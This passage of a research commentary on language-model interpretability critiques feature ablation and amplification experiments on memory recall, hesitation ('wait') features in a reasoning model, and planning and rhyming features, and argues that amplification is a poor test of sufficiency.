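All four sign patterns appear in the recall scores. At a factor of 5, ablation and amplification both lower recall in the 4B model, and also in the 0.6B model if we count a fall of .004. In the 8B model, ablation lowers recall and amplification raises it, while the 14B model shows the reverse. At a factor of 10, amplification raises recall in the 0.6B, 4B and 14B models. The 0.6B and 4B models then show the same pattern as the 8B model, and both interventions raise recall in the 14B model. The sign pattern therefore depends on the multiplier as well as the features.

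The 8B model is the only one in which amplification improved recall at every strength, though the gains are small. At a factor of 5, recall rose by .032, or 16 of the 500 questions if each counts once. The 95% interval for that score (.91 to .95) excludes the original .900, but the original score also has a margin of error of about .026. Multiplying random features by five changed the scores by less than one percentage point, which is some evidence that the gain is real. Answer accuracy rose by .024 at the same factor and fell below its original level at a factor of 10.

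Mao and colleagues conclude that amplification works only where a circuit is "both concentrated and mature". One success among four models is weak evidence for this rule. In their own ablation tests, Write is much more concentrated in the 4B model than in the 8B, and the 4B model has larger causal gaps for all three operations. Yet multiplying the 4B features by five failed badly. The rule therefore holds only if the 4B circuit counts as immature, and they have no independent measure of maturity.

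The strangest result is that the 4B model's recall falls to .218 at a factor of 5 but recovers to .866 at a factor of 10, slightly above the unedited system. The paper suggests a "scale-specific resonance at 5×", but doesn't test this or propose a mechanism.

The low point at a factor of 5 appears across model sizes. In the 0.6B model, recall is lowest at 5 and recovers to .546 at 10, although the paper says it degrades as the multiplier grows. The 14B model also scores lowest at 5 and recovers at 10. Three models with different widths and depths, and two kinds of transcoder between them, therefore all do worst at the same multiplier, where two of them have the same score of .218.

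A model could in principle recover at higher strengths. Adding a third term, max(0, z − 12), to the toy feature's contribution leaves the contribution unchanged at the first five factors. At a factor of 10, where z is 20, the contribution becomes 10 − 17 + 8 = 1, the same as with no intervention. But the third term has to cancel the damage almost exactly, and in the full system something similar would have to happen across whole written facts and in three different models.

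I suspect the experiment more than the models, because a fault in how the factor-5 or factor-10 runs applied the edit could produce the same dip in several models. A fault that affected every factor-5 run is less likely, because multiplying random features by five did almost no harm. The random controls covered only factors 0 and 5, so they can't rule out a fault at factor 10. Mao and colleagues argue that these two controls bound the multipliers in between, which is reasonable for 2 and 3 but doesn't cover 10. Running factors of 4, 6 and 8, with a random control at 10, and reading some of the replies would probably show whether the experiment caused the dip.

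### Why the token test and the pipeline disagree

Multiplying Read features by five in the 8B model lowers the probability of the expected first token by .722, but multiplying Write and Read features by five in the pipeline raises answer accuracy from .574 to .598. The two experiments differ in several ways, so these results may not contradict each other.

The two experiments changed different features. Amplifying only the ten most recurrent Read features might cause harm that amplifying the full set does not. The pipeline also amplifies Write features, which could lead the model to store more facts and so improve recall, even if each answer became less certain.

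The outcomes also differ. The pipeline accepts a correct answer in different words, and it gives the model more than one chance at some facts. Each question has one to four sessions with relevant information, so a fact the model misses in one session may appear in another. But errors can accumulate, because Read cannot use a fact that Write has lost. This may partly explain why ablation damaged the 8B model's recall so much, although it lowered the model's Write target only moderately.

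The prompts also differ, because the token test uses only those on which the operation succeeded, while the pipeline includes all the questions the model normally gets wrong. Lowering the probability of the top token can help only when the model's answer is wrong, and may otherwise replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

Attention may also contribute. Mao and colleagues froze it in the token test but don't say whether they did so in the pipeline. If it wasn't frozen, changes in attention could have offset some of the amplification, or could equally have made the damage at 4B worse.

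### Necessity and sufficiency

Researchers often say that ablation tests whether a feature is necessary for an output and amplification tests whether it is sufficient. The claim about ablation is roughly right for a given prompt, if "necessary" means that the output becomes less likely without the feature. The ten Read features in the 8B model aren't necessary in the ordinary sense, since the target keeps an average probability of at least .572 without them.

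The second half is wrong more often. A feature is sufficient if its presence produces the output when the other relevant features are absent. Amplification leaves all of those features in place and makes one of them stronger. Two toy rules show how far apart the tests can be. Features A and B each have a normal activation of 1, and the numbers give the support for the target:

| Rule | Both present | A ablated | A multiplied by 5 | A alone at normal strength |
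|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both: max(0, A + B − 1) | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Needs either: min(1, A + B) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the first rule, A does nothing without B. But ablating A lowers the target's probability and amplifying A raises it, so people would usually conclude that A is necessary and sufficient. Under the second rule, A is sufficient by itself, yet neither ablating nor amplifying it has any effect.

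A drop in the target's probability under amplification doesn't show that a feature is insufficient either. In the threshold example, the feature raises the target's logit by 1 at normal strength, and only activation above the threshold lowers it.

A better test of sufficiency adds the feature to a run that lacks it. Clamping can do this, unlike multiplication, but some researchers also call clamping "amplification". *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, defines ablation as setting a transcoder feature to zero and amplification as setting it to a positive constant. Whether an amplification result is evidence about sufficiency can therefore depend on which definition the experimenter used.

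### Removing and adding hesitation features

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, come much closer to testing both properties. They studied why a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, so often writes "wait" and reconsiders its answer. Its developers made it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the output of a larger reasoning model. For each layer, Hu and colleagues trained a transcoder adapter, a sparse network that runs alongside the original model's MLP and adds the change that fine-tuning made to that MLP. Together, the adapters have about 229,000 features.

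They compared two starting points. One has the full adapter and behaves much like the reasoning model. The other, which they call the hybrid, has no adapter and combines the reasoning model's attention and embeddings with the original model's MLPs. The hybrid gives short answers and rarely writes "wait".

An attribution graph suggested that two groups of features were responsible. They identified 4,812 "hesitation output" features, which promote words such as "wait" and "hmm", and 811 "template" features, which are active on the formatting tokens around the user's message. They removed these groups from the full adapter, and separately added them to the hybrid:

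| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Full adapter | 5.5 |
| Full adapter without hesitation output features | 1.5 |
| Full adapter without either group | 0.5 |
| Hybrid | Near 0 |
| Hybrid with template features | 0.2 |
| Hybrid with hesitation output features | 1.5 |
| Hybrid with both groups | 8.2 |

Adding a feature here means giving it its normal activation on the text being processed, whereas amplifying it would multiply that activation. Removing or adding as many as 50,000 random features had smaller effects than doing the same to these 5,623.

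Hu and colleagues call the features necessary and sufficient for hesitation. The features are approximately necessary, since removing them eliminates about nine-tenths of the "waits". Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this is unsurprising, because they selected features that promote such words. The results of adding features are more informative. Adding the two groups separately brings the rate to 0.2 and 1.5, but adding them together brings it to 8.2, much as expected from the "needs both" rule. Neither group is sufficient alone, and the pair is sufficient only in a model that already has the reasoning model's attention and embeddings.

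The rate of 8.2 is also higher than the full adapter's 5.5, so some of the features left out must normally reduce how often the model writes "wait". Adding about 5,000 more features that are active just before hesitation words lowered the rate to the full adapter's level without changing response length. Hu and colleagues suggest that these features vary the wording, so that the model sometimes continues with another phrase.

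Removing both groups from the adapter cut response length by more than half. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, a set of competition problems called AIME25. The features are therefore close to necessary for writing "wait", but accuracy mostly doesn't depend on them.

Removing the features was nearly harmless in the approximation, but the result carried over only partly to the reasoning model itself. To remove the features there, Hu and colleagues added copies with their outputs reversed. Copies at full strength, which should cancel the features completely, made the text incoherent. At half strength, responses became shorter with a slightly larger loss of accuracy. Hu and colleagues suspect that the edit shifts the inputs to the adapter's features away from those it was trained on.

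### Planning features on different prompts

Hanna and Ameisen amplified planning features only on prompts that a model got wrong, which avoided the ceiling on amplification. But they ablated the features only on prompts that the model got right, so no prompt has both results, and their data can't be used to place any feature in one of the four rows.

Hanna and Ameisen's other tasks show the limits of this design. In one, the model must choose between "is" and "are" after a subtraction, as in "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". Ablation generally lowered the probability of the correct verb and amplification raised it, but only when the answer was "is". The models never failed on "are", so there was nothing to amplify. In a Spanish task with the articles "el" and "la", neither intervention had much effect. Hanna and Ameisen attribute this mainly to a lack of active planning features.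 If they are right, we can learn little from this result about what such features would do if they were present.

They also ran something closer to a test of sufficiency by steering models with the planning features from the a/an task while the models continued unrelated children's stories. The models often wrote the planned word, such as "accountant", but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it. Planning features can therefore be enough to produce a word but not the article that goes with it, even though amplifying them on the original prompts made "an" much more likely.

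The clearest opposite effects come from work on rhyming couplets, which scaled features active near the end of a line of verse by factors of 5 and −5. Boosting these features early in the second line made all but the smallest model rhyme more than two tokens sooner than usual. Reversing them throughout the line cut the same models' rhyming accuracy to below 20% on couplets they had originally rhymed correctly. Boosting also sometimes made models keep rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".
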